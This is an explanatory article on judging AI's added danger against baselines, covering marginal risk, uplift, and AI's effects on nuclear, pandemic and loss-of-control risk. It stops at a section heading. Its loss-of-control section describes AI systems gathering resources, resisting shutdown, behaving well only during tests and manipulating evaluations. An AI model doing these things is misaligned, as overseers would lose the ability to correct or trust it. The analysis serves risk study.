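# How AI Affects Existing Global Risks, and What Baseline to Judge Its Added Danger Against

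## What does it mean to judge AI's danger against a baseline?

Nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and economic inequality threatened people long before modern artificial intelligence (AI). AI may worsen these dangers, for instance by helping a terrorist plan an attack, or reduce them, for instance by speeding up vaccine research. It may also bring dangers that only AI could cause, such as an AI system that escapes its developers' control. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how large these effects are, partly because they compare AI with different things, often without saying so.

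A baseline is the state of the world chosen for comparison. A chatbot that explains how a disease spreads gives people a good deal of new information in a world without search engines but very little in a world with them, so it can look dangerous against one baseline and harmless against another. Most of the vocabulary for such comparisons comes from safety engineering, the field that works out how reliable an aircraft or a reactor has to be.

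### Risk and marginal risk

In safety engineering, risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The wording comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard for product safety, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies it to AI by counting events "caused or exacerbated by AI". *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act has almost the same definition. Some business standards define risk more broadly, as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) limit risk to harm and consider benefits only when they ask how much risk is acceptable. Under their definition, an AI-designed vaccine still counts, because it lowers the risk of a pandemic.

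A probability means little without a specified event and period. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that a single interaction with an AI system rarely causes harm, while the chance that some interaction causes harm during a year can be high. Suppose that one conversation in a million ends in serious harm and that people hold ten million conversations a year. The risk per conversation is then 0.0001%, and the chance of at least one serious harm in the year is above 99.9%. Both figures are correct, but subtracting one from the other makes no sense. The length of the period matters too. Koessler and colleagues note that a twelve-month window would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

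Absolute risk is the whole likelihood and severity of a harm, whatever its causes. Marginal risk is a difference:

marginal risk = risk with AI − risk in the baseline

*MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a framework for organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system, uses the same subtraction, written as ΔR = R(new) − R(baseline). A positive result means the new system adds risk, and a negative one means it reduces risk. R is a vector, with separate entries for reliability, security, fairness, privacy and so on, so a system can be safer on one entry and more dangerous on another. Similarly, if AI lowers the global risk of pandemics but raises that of cyberattacks, the subtraction gives two results and no rule for weighing them against each other.

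Chen and colleagues give the example of an organisation that has two people score each application and calls in a third when the scores differ by more than, say, one point. The organisation is considering replacing one of the two reviewers with a language model. Nobody knows which past scores were right, so the absolute risk of either arrangement can't be computed, but the organisation can still compare their results on the same applications. Chen and colleagues add that the old arrangement also carries risk, because human reviewers are inconsistent and sometimes biased. Organisations tend to accept these flaws because nothing has gone badly wrong so far or because they have no better option.

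Much of the appeal of marginal risk is that it can be easier to measure than absolute risk. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief on AI companies' safety policies, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) say this is generally true because catastrophes are rare and evidence about their probability is thin. That seems right for test scores and reviewers' decisions. Using marginal risk helps less with the yearly chance of a nuclear war, because the difference between two very uncertain estimates is also very uncertain unless both contain the same errors, which cancel out. Marginal risk also doesn't show whether the total risk is tolerable, since an increase from 1% to 1.2% counts the same as one from 20% to 20.2%.

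### Background risk, risk factors and uplift

Background risk is the risk that would exist without AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose assessing something close to it as a separate step in any study of misuse. They want analysts to set out how much of the harm already happens and which defences already exist before asking how much risk an open model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, adds (its marginal risk). For example, criminals sent fraudulent emails before language models could write them, and a spam filter may catch an email whether a person or a model wrote it. They checked seven published analyses of misuse against their framework and found six incomplete. They stress that the six could still be correct, but do not on their own show an increase in marginal risk. Their "existing risk" includes whatever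 closed models contribute, so it matches background risk only loosely.

AI can also raise a danger without directly causing it. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term existential risk factor for a situation or event that may not itself threaten humanity's future but makes an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects) more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, illustrate Ord's definition with a war that might leave humanity's future intact, yet push the countries involved towards using nuclear or biological weapons, or towards building worse ones. AI could work in the same indirect way, for instance by worsening relations between states. Whether an estimate of marginal risk includes this depends on which effects are counted. Koessler and colleagues mention the option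 of counting only first-order effects, those that stem directly from building or using a system, and an analyst who does this will miss most of a risk factor's effects.

Uplift is a narrower measure of how much better a person or group does at a harmful task with AI than with other tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an uplift study as one that compares people who have access to an AI model with a relevant baseline, such as people who have the internet but no AI.

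Uplift contributes to marginal risk but is not the same thing. In an invented example, the chance that some group attempts an attack in a given year is 2%, and AI raises the group's chance of success from 10% to 15%. The uplift is 5 percentage points, but the yearly risk of a successful attack rises by 0.1 points, from 0.2% to 0.3%. If more groups also try because success is easier, and the chance of an attempt doubles to 4%, the yearly risk becomes 0.6%. An experiment that measured only success rates would not detect this further increase.

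### Before AI and without AI

"The world without AI" can mean the world as it was before AI arrived, or the world as it would be today had AI never arrived. People conflate these two baselines, which can differ greatly.

Suppose that the yearly chance of some catastrophe was 0.5% before AI. Without AI, other changes since then, such as worse relations between states and cheaper laboratory equipment, would have raised it to 0.8% by now. With AI, it is 1.0%. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the full increase of 0.5 percentage points to AI. A counterfactual comparison, which measures today's risk against what it would be if AI alone were absent, would attribute only 0.2 points to AI, because the other 0.3 would have come anyway.

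The before-and-after figure can exaggerate the harm from AI, but it can also hide harm or make AI appear responsible for a danger it has reduced. Two variations on the invented case illustrate these last two errors.

| Invented case | Before AI | Today without AI | Today with AI | Before-and-after difference | Counterfactual difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI adds to a growing danger | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.0% | +0.5 points | +0.2 points |
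| AI reduces a growing danger | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% | +0.2 points | −0.1 points |
| AI adds to a shrinking danger | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0 | +0.2 points |

The counterfactual difference is the right measure of what AI has done. It includes the risk AI adds by making other causes more dangerous, so it doesn't divide the blame neatly among causes. Koessler and colleagues borrow the same idea from law, where under the "but-for test" something caused a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. The before-and-after difference is still useful because a government preparing for the catastrophe faces the full 1.0%, whatever raised it.

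Nobody can observe the baseline, which is the risk that would exist if AI were not used. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with bail. Once a court has detained a defendant, no one can find out what that person would have done if released. Analysts of AI risk therefore have to estimate the baseline indirectly. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), modellers break a scenario into separate quantities and estimate each one as if nobody used language models, relying heavily on the past frequency of such events, case studies and expert review. They then estimate how much the use of language models adds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies a similar procedure to about nine kinds of cyberattack, comparing the baseline with a world in which every attacker makes full use of AI.

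Past frequencies describe the world before AI. Using them to estimate today's risk without AI means adjusting for everything else that has changed, which requires judgement. An uplift study, which compares people doing a task with and without AI, avoids this problem for that task because both groups work in the same year with the same search engines and equipment, but no such control group exists for the risk of nuclear war.

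### Why percentage points

An increase in risk can be measured in absolute or relative terms. A rise from 0.8% to 1.0% is an absolute increase of 0.2 percentage points and a relative increase of 25%. Koessler and colleagues recommend the absolute measure. They note that if heart attacks and shark attacks each killed 5% more people, the rise in heart attacks would be by far the greater harm. With invented figures, a 5% increase adds 5,000 deaths to 100,000 but only half a death to ten, so the percentage alone doesn't show how many more people die.

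Doubling a very small probability adds very little danger, even though it can sound alarming. An AI system that raises a danger from one in a billion to two in a billion has doubled it, but has added only one chance in a billion. One that raises a danger from 10% to 11% has increased it by only a tenth, but has added a full percentage point.

Loose wording makes this worse. In their introduction, Koessler and colleagues write of a company accepting "a 0.01% increase in the risk" that someone acquires a biological weapon. If the risk starts at 1%, it rises to 1.01% if the phrase means percentage points but only to 1.0001% if it means relative growth, a hundredfold difference in the size of the increase. They avoid this ambiguity in their abstract by writing "percentage points".

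A difference in percentage points measures the change in a harm's likelihood, but not in its severity. If AI left the yearly chance of a pandemic at 1% but raised the expected death toll from one million to two million, the difference would be zero percentage points, even though expected deaths per year would rise from 10,000 to 20,000. The comparison with the baseline therefore has to include severity for harms that vary in size, while probability alone is nearly enough for human extinction because its severity is more or less fixed.

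### Which baselines people use, and when the baseline is zero

In practice few people compare an AI system with a whole imagined world. They pick something closer to hand. Williams and colleagues list the main options, and the setting that Chen and colleagues study fits beside the first of them:

- Human performance on the same task, or the existing process that the AI system would replace.
- The state of the world in an earlier year, such as the AI models available in 2023.
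- The developer's own previous model.
- A competitor's model.

Developers differ in which of these baselines they choose, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of a shared baseline among the field's unsolved problems. The widest split is between what *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) calls pre-AI baselines, which leave out modern AI, and post-AI baselines, which include the most risk-enabling models already available. Definitions of marginal risk differ too. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it relative to "existing models or other technologies", while *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* measures it against a world in which nobody uses language models. Two analysts can therefore both report a "marginal risk" for the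 same system but measure it against different baselines.

How much the choice of baseline matters depends on the kind of danger. When AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, the baseline is above zero, so the marginal risk (the risk AI adds) depends on which baseline is subtracted from the total. Koessler and colleagues think marginal risk is usually the better measure for such dangers. They distinguish these from dangers that AI creates, such as AI acting against human control. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* makes a similar exception for scenarios in which humans lose control of AI, noting that these have no baseline in the ordinary sense.

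A danger that only AI can cause has a baseline of zero in any world without AI, whether that is the world before AI or today's world with AI removed. Its marginal risk therefore equals its absolute risk. If its yearly chance is 0.2%, the absolute risk is 0.2% and the marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points. The relative increase is undefined, because calculating it would require dividing by zero. If the baseline includes AI systems already in use, they may account for part of the 0.2%, so a new model's marginal risk can be smaller than the absolute risk even though only AI can cause the danger.

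## Does AI mainly worsen older dangers or create new ones?

Researchers disagree about how much of AI's danger comes from new risks, whose baseline without AI would be zero. Some think AI mainly makes known dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics, more likely or more severe. Others most fear that people will lose control of very capable AI systems, a catastrophe that could not happen without AI. A third group expects AI to transform society but thinks its effects, good and bad, will depend mainly on the institutions that adopt it. Many hold parts of more than one view, and much of the argument is about which danger deserves money and attention first.

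### AI as a multiplier of known dangers

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) argues that AI, for now, mostly worsens existing dangers and is "not currently creating entirely new categories of harm". The federation, a think tank, held workshops on AI in biology, cyberattacks, nuclear weapons and the military with over 300 participants. It found that AI reduces the skill an attacker needs, speeds up the steps of an attack and ties computer systems more closely to physical ones. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against an unchecked race to superintelligence, funded the work, so any funder bias would more likely have favored finding new dangers. The conclusion covers only present systems, and the federation adds that more capable ones may produce entirely new threats.

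Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had worked out the links in more detail four years earlier. Their paper, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, diagrams seven kinds of path from the AI of 2022 to an existential catastrophe, none of which starts from a human-level system.

Two of the paths involve relations between states. Governments that believe they are in an AI arms race may neglect safety and divert money and attention from other dangers. The rivalry may also make war between great powers more likely, and with it the use of nuclear or biological weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen include cyberattacks here too, because they think cyberattacks contribute to existential risk mainly by damaging relations between states.

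Another path runs through what people read. Social media companies use AI to choose posts that hold attention, which can favour falsehoods and anger. A misinformed public is less likely to follow health advice in a pandemic, and a polarised legislature finds it harder to pass climate laws. The remaining four paths are shorter:

- Technology companies may become powerful enough to bend regulation. In 2021 Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site during a dispute over a law that would make platforms pay for news.
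- AI surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely, which would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.
- Malicious people could use AI to design pathogens or to target disinformation.
- Training large models uses energy and so adds to carbon emissions.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively rank AI's effect on relations between states as the most important, because it reaches five of the six sources of risk in their diagram. The ranking is highly uncertain, as they acknowledge, because one strong link can matter more than five weak ones and they don't estimate how strong any link is. They also deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits, so the diagram shows how AI could add to existential risk but not whether it does so on balance. One path in the diagram leads to a new danger, because developers in an arms race might cut corners and build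 a future system that nobody can control.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

To work out where AI acts on a danger, the Federation of American Scientists uses a formula that is common in American national security work:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers the people or groups who might do harm, along with their intentions and abilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let an attack succeed or an accident happen, and consequence is the harm that follows. Separating the three helps explain why the risk from polio fell steeply even though the virus still exists. Vaccination made people much less vulnerable and slowed the spread of the disease.

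AI can raise all three terms. It raises the threat when it lets a small criminal gang run a cyberattack that once took a skilled team. It raises vulnerability when an army relies on AI to sort its intelligence, because an enemy can corrupt the data and officers may trust the output too readily. It raises the consequence when it shortens the time leaders have to check a report, so that a mistake someone would once have caught leads to a military strike.

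Because the terms multiply, modest increases in each can produce a large increase in risk. If AI raised each term by 20%, the risk would rise by 73% (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 1.73). But if AI made attackers 50% more dangerous and helped defenders cut vulnerability by a third, the risk would stay the same (1.5 × ⅔ = 1). Someone who studied only AI's effect on attackers would wrongly conclude that the risk had risen by 50%.

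Multiplying a baseline of zero still gives zero, however, so a danger that only AI can cause has to enter as a separate product:

total risk = (human threat × vulnerability × consequence) + (AI threat × vulnerability × consequence)

The vulnerability and consequence can differ between the two products. People who see AI as a multiplier expect it to mainly affect the human product, while people who fear loss of control expect the AI product to become the larger of the two.

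The federation warns against taking its formula literally. Attackers adapt, so a defender who fixes one weakness may only send them to another. The formula fits loss of control even less well, because vulnerabilities such as poor training or weak oversight can themselves create the threat, a hostile AI system.

### Loss of control as a new danger

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is impossible or extremely difficult. The argument for expecting this starts with training, in which developers reward things they can measure, such as whether a person rates an answer highly, that only approximate what they want. A system may therefore learn a goal that nobody intended. Money, computing power and continued operation would help with almost any ambitious goal, so a capable enough system would have reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown.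 It would also have reason to behave well during tests. If its owners then gave it access to their networks and accounts, it could do damage from the inside, as a disloyal employee can.

Experiments give this argument some support. The Federation of American Scientists cites controlled tests in which models manipulated their evaluations or resisted shutdown. Critics object that many of these tests used artificial situations and told the model to pursue a goal. Such tests show that a model can behave this way, but not how often it would in ordinary use. In May 2026 the federation judged that AI systems did not yet appear to have all the abilities a loss-of-control scenario would require.

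The federation describes a fast and a slow way that people could lose control to AI. In the fast one, AI takes over AI research and each generation of systems builds a more capable successor, until people can no longer monitor them. In the slow one, governments, companies and armies hand over one decision after another to AI until people have little influence left, although no single system seized power. To show the possible scale, the federation points to self-copying things that have already spread out of control, even though they could not plan. The NotPetya malware of 2017 did more than $10 billion of damage, and COVID-19 cost the world economy more than $10 trillion.

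Toby Ord compared the danger from AI with older dangers in *The Precipice* (2020) by estimating the chance that each would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

| Danger | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with ours | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |

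If these figures are roughly right, loss of control matters far more for humanity's long-term survival than anything AI does to nuclear or climate risk. Even if AI were responsible for all of the nuclear and climate risk, that would total 0.2 percentage points, compared with 10 for AI itself. Engineered pandemics are the only other danger in the table large enough that AI could add whole percentage points by multiplying the existing risk.

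The indirect effects could be larger. Ord guessed that about a tenth of all existential risk this century would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another. He put the total risk at one in six, so by his estimates great-power war accounts for about 1.7 percentage points. That is many times his figure for nuclear war and supports Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's decision to put relations between states first.

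Ord's numbers are one person's considered judgement, and he says each could easily be three times too high or too low. If his AI figure were three times too high and his nuclear figure three times too low, the AI risk would still be about eleven times the nuclear risk. The error could be larger, because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate, so the 10% rests almost entirely on argument.

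The figures also leave out most of what people fear about nuclear war. A war that killed a billion people would probably leave survivors able to rebuild, so it would not count as an existential catastrophe. Some disagreements are therefore smaller than they look. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who founded AMI Labs, considers an AI doomsday "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Despite appearances, this could be consistent with Ord's table, because a nuclear holocaust could be fairly likely and still seldom be existential. Other differences are real. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance of an AI doomsday at 99.99%. Even here, Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

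### Why institutions may matter most

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that advanced AI will transform society, but they expect the pace to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. They chart opinions by how seriously someone takes AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks in its way. They attribute to many heads of AI companies the view that superintelligence will simply overcome these bottlenecks, and they criticise it.

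This position draws on a comparison with electricity, which raised productivity only after owners had reorganised their factories around it. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) calls electricity and the internet "normal" technologies despite their great effects, and objects to treating AI as something like a separate species.

If they are right, the danger of an AI system depends heavily on who uses it and how. Suppose two countries install the same AI tool for detecting missile launches. One requires an independent check before anyone acts on a warning, and the other drops its older checks to save time. The tool may reduce the risk of war in the first country and raise it in the second, so no single figure for the tool's marginal risk would be correct. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want a broad set of defences. They see matching AI's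 goals to human ones as only one of these defences, and call society's resilience the most neglected.

Research on accidents gives this position mixed support. The Federation of American Scientists describes studies of aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants, which found that disciplined organisations can run hazardous systems with very few accidents. A rival theory holds that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another faster than operators can respond. This theory may fit AI better, because AI makes many systems faster and harder to understand, and rapid competition makes discipline harder to maintain.

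Institutions' slowness to change also protects people less from misuse of AI than from its hasty adoption. A hospital may need years to reorganise around AI, but a criminal can start using a new model the day it comes out. The comparison with electricity is therefore better evidence that AI's benefits will spread slowly than that its harms will.

### What would remain without the older hazard, or without AI?

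To sort cases, it helps to ask whether the harm would remain if the older hazard were gone, and whether it would remain if AI were gone. The harm has to be described by its outcome, such as "a nuclear war", because "a nuclear war that AI causes" requires AI by definition.

| Case | Without the older hazard | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI misreads sensor data and sets off a nuclear war | No: there are no nuclear weapons to launch | Yes: false alarms happened before modern AI |
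| Terrorists use a chatbot to help make a pathogen and start a pandemic | No: they have no pathogen to make | Yes, though probably with a lower chance |
| AI surveillance keeps a repressive government in power for good | No: there is no such government | Repression would remain, but might not last |
| An AI system escapes control and takes over computer networks | Yes: it needs no older weapon | No |
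| An AI system escapes control and starts a pandemic | Only if it finds another way to do as much harm | A pandemic could still happen, but the hostile AI would be gone |

In the first two cases, AI adds to a danger that exists without it. The 1983 false alarm in the Soviet early-warning system, which the officer Stanislav Petrov rightly ignored, shows that faulty machines could have started a nuclear war long before modern AI. The surveillance case is harder to classify, because permanent repression may need both a government that wants it and technology that makes it possible. Bales's polycrisis model and Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk cover such combinations.

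An escaped AI system that takes over computer networks is a new danger by either question. One that starts a pandemic is both a new danger and an older one, because the hostile actor is new but the weapon is not. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor* similarly treats military AI as both a possible global catastrophic risk in itself and a contributor to others, especially where it intersects with nuclear weapons. Adding "risk from AI" to "risk from pandemics" as if they were separate would count a pandemic started by AI twice.

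### Could AI cause extinction with existing weapons?

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examines this overlap. Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist who worked on the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American). He and two colleagues hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by working out how AI might kill every human being with nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate. They asked only whether AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

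They found no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. The nine nuclear powers have more than 12,000 warheads, but people live too far apart for the warheads to hit everyone. The resulting fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all the world's farmland.

Pathogens worried the RAND researchers more. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but AI would also have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report's conclusion that it could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario but could not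 rule it out.

The clearest threat came from greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic the world produces in a year, could make the planet uninhabitable. The RAND team called this a true extinction threat and said it might refute their hypothesis, but they could not say what AI would add to the danger. Even without AI, a human group that wanted extinction and could build and hide the factories would pose the same threat.

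Vermeer writes in Scientific American that AI would need four things in every scenario: the goal of causing extinction, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and a way to keep running once its human maintainers were dead. He thinks an attempt would fail if any one were missing, but that somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

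The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns about such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that an AI would not need to kill everyone to take control. It points to the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 of the country's nine million people (about 0.01%) and led the Netherlands to surrender. The comparison understates the force involved, because the German army had already invaded and was threatening to bomb other cities. But conquerors usually win without killing most of the conquered, and an AI that had taken power could cause extinction later by any method. The group also objects that RAND gave no reason why a very capable AI would limit itself to three methods.

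RAND's work is therefore good evidence that using known weapons to kill everyone is very hard. It has little bearing on Ord's 10% estimate, which includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

### Do warnings about new dangers distract from old ones?

Some critics think talk of an AI catastrophe is itself harmful. The Federation of American Scientists describes a "mirage" view, whose holders think the industry has greatly oversold AI. They worry that governments preoccupied with future superintelligence will neglect fraud, biased systems, the exploitation of workers and products that don't work. That preoccupation could also distract officials from nuclear weapons and climate change. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mention warnings that COVID-19 was drawing attention away from both.

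Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this charge in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Whatever they read, people worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

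This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's dangers. However, the experiments did not measure whether people became less concerned about nuclear war or climate change, and they recorded opinions soon after people had read a few headlines. Officials have limited budgets and parliamentary time, so they could still be distracted even if voters can worry about several things at once.

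How much efforts to reduce old and new dangers compete depends on what governments fund. Vermeer recommends cutting the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance, all of which would reduce the danger whether a person or an AI system was behind an attack. He also supports AI safety research, partly because it would help with lesser but more certain harms. The conflict is sharper over a pause in AI development, which Vermeer opposes because of the benefits people would lose. The Existential Risk Observatory considers his wait-and-see approach irresponsible.

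## How does AI change the risk of nuclear war?

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so there are too few past nuclear wars to calculate a yearly rate. Researchers usually ask experts or skilled forecasters instead. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, surveyed 110 experts on nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Respondents estimated how likely it was that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within five years.

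| Group | People | Median forecast | Middle half of answers | Median as a yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 110 | 5% | 1–18.5% | about 0.25% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15–2.3% | about 0.05% |
| Members of the public | 401 | 10% | 1–35% | about 0.5% |

The yearly figures assume that the risk stays constant from spring 2024 to 2045. The cumulative risk grows with each year that the yearly risk persists, which matters to any argument about delaying a technology that might reduce it.

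It is hard to know whether to believe the superforecasters or the experts. Superforecasters have shown their accuracy mostly on questions that resolved within six months, and this one covers two decades. Experts have given high estimates before. In 2005, the median estimate among 79 specialists was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack came, although that forecast implied an 80% chance of none. Toby Ord's 0.1% estimate for nuclear war covers only existential catastrophes, while the other estimates here concern a much smaller disaster.

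These are also forecasts of absolute risk, so participants could include whatever they expected AI to do by 2045. Nobody asked them to imagine a world without it. Only one of the six general policies they assessed directly involved AI, by limiting its use in nuclear command. The background risk without AI could therefore be somewhat lower or higher than the medians.

### A background that is rising anyway

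New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, hold Russia mostly responsible. They add that Russia is developing new weapons to get past missile defences, and that China is on course to go from roughly 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035. Most countries have promised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, but the treaty's 2026 review conference failed, as the previous two had.

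Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, see a further danger in the war in Iran. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and they think Trump's psychology makes an unwise order more likely. This is an opinion about one man, but the risk it concerns would exist without AI.

Rivalry over AI may have worsened relations between the great powers a little further, but otherwise these changes owe little to AI. Attributing the whole difference between 2023 and 2026 to AI would wrongly include the effect of losing New START. The right baseline is a world without AI in which New START has still ended.

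Williams, Karger and colleagues collected forecasts of catastrophe in spring 2024, before these developments. A new survey might well produce higher numbers. But it would be a mistake simply to raise the old forecasts, because the participants with high forecasts had already cited weakening arms control, and everyone knew when New START would expire.

### Warnings, and the people who act on them

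*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI out of launch decisions. Chatham House would like every nuclear-armed state to join that agreement (*What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, 2025).

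Such promises still allow AI into the sensors, analysis and advice that a leader relies on. The United States is modernising its nuclear command, control and communications, the network that carries warnings to the president and relays the president's orders. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. AI would partly replace older software in these systems, so the fair baseline for judging its added risk is that software together with the officers who monitor it.

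Real attacks are so rare that almost every alarm is false, even with a good warning system. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, and the system raises a false alarm one day in a thousand, only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If AI prevented nine-tenths of the false alarms, about one in a hundred would be real, and officers would still have to recognize the other 99 as false.

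A better system can make disbelief harder:

risk of war by mistake ≈ false alarms per year × chance that leaders act on one

If false alarms become a tenth as common, but leaders become ten times as likely to act on one because the warning system is so rarely wrong, the risk of war from a false alarm stays the same. Stanislav Petrov dismissed the Soviet false alarm of 1983 partly because he knew the system was new and didn't fully trust it.

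AI would also have to recognise a nuclear attack without any real examples to learn from. Chatham House considers the difference between peacetime and crisis data one of the main challenges to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. In a crisis, states disperse their bombers, send submarines to sea and jam radar. A system trained on peacetime data would receive its least familiar data when a mistake would do the most harm. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* calls this kind of weakness brittleness and treats it as a reason to fear giving AI any power to launch nuclear weapons.

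The 2024 survey allows a rough estimate of how much mistaken launches matter. The median expert saw a 1.3% chance that, before 2030, some state would fire nuclear weapons in the false belief that it was under attack. If that happened, the median expert would triple the forecast of a catastrophe, from 5% to about 15%. Suppose AI doubled the chance of such a mistake:

added risk ≈ 1.3% × (15% − 5%) ≈ 0.13 percentage points

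The result from the superforecasters' figures is 0.002 points. Both results are crude because they combine medians from separate questions, and because a mistaken launch would change people's forecasts partly through what it revealed about the world.

AI's speed could lower or raise the risk of nuclear war. A missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States, and one from a nearby submarine takes less. If AI sorts sensor data in seconds where analysts needed minutes, leaders gain time to think. Slovic and Lin (2026) worry in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that present systems could instead speed up escalation, amplify blind spots in human judgement and flood decision-makers with information. Agahi is more hopeful that AI could improve how information is processed, verified and presented.

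Both views could be right, but about different tools. A program that compares a warning with three other sensors and shows where the readings differ gives a president a reason to wait. If a program instead produces new strike options every minute, the president has more to read in the same half hour. If the enemy's forces also move faster, some of the time saved is lost.

States can look for these weaknesses before a crisis by holding fail-safe reviews, in which they search their own nuclear systems for ways a false alarm, malfunction or human error could lead to a launch, and plan how to prevent them. The median expert in the survey thought that reviews by all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 20%, while the median superforecaster thought 10%. AI could help, for instance by finding faults in old software. But engineers can hold a review without AI, so only the improvement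 AI makes to the review counts as an effect of AI. Some participants thought governments might hold reviews because of worry about AI and cyberattacks.

### Finding hidden weapons

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. States therefore hide some of their weapons, mostly on submarines and mobile launchers. A World Economic Forum article (2018) describes how AI could expose these weapons by combining drone footage, satellite data and even social media posts into a complete picture of an enemy's forces. A state that feared losing its weapons in a first strike might build more, put them on higher alert or, in a crisis, fire them before it lost them.

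Better tracking of individual submarines could greatly raise the chance of finding a whole fleet. Suppose a country has four submarines at sea and its enemy has an independent 50% chance of locating each. The chance of locating all four is about 6%. If AI raises the chance for each submarine to 90%, the chance of locating all four rises to about 66%. The enemy would still have to destroy them all at once, and might not trust the estimate enough to try. But a frightened government could act even if it were far from certain.

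Participants in the 2024 survey by Williams, Karger and colleagues were less worried. Their median forecast for the risk of nuclear war did not change when they were asked to suppose that missile submarines became easier to detect. This is evidence against treating the loss of hidden forces as a large danger on its own, though some participants expected an effect. States can also use AI to keep their forces hidden, by planning less predictable patrols or making better decoys.

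The same ability to search images could support arms control. Analysts could use AI to look for new missile silos or check whether a country had dismantled its launchers, and a government that could check would have less reason to assume the worst. New START expired in February 2026, so this benefit depends on countries first reaching a new agreement.

### False information and automated threats

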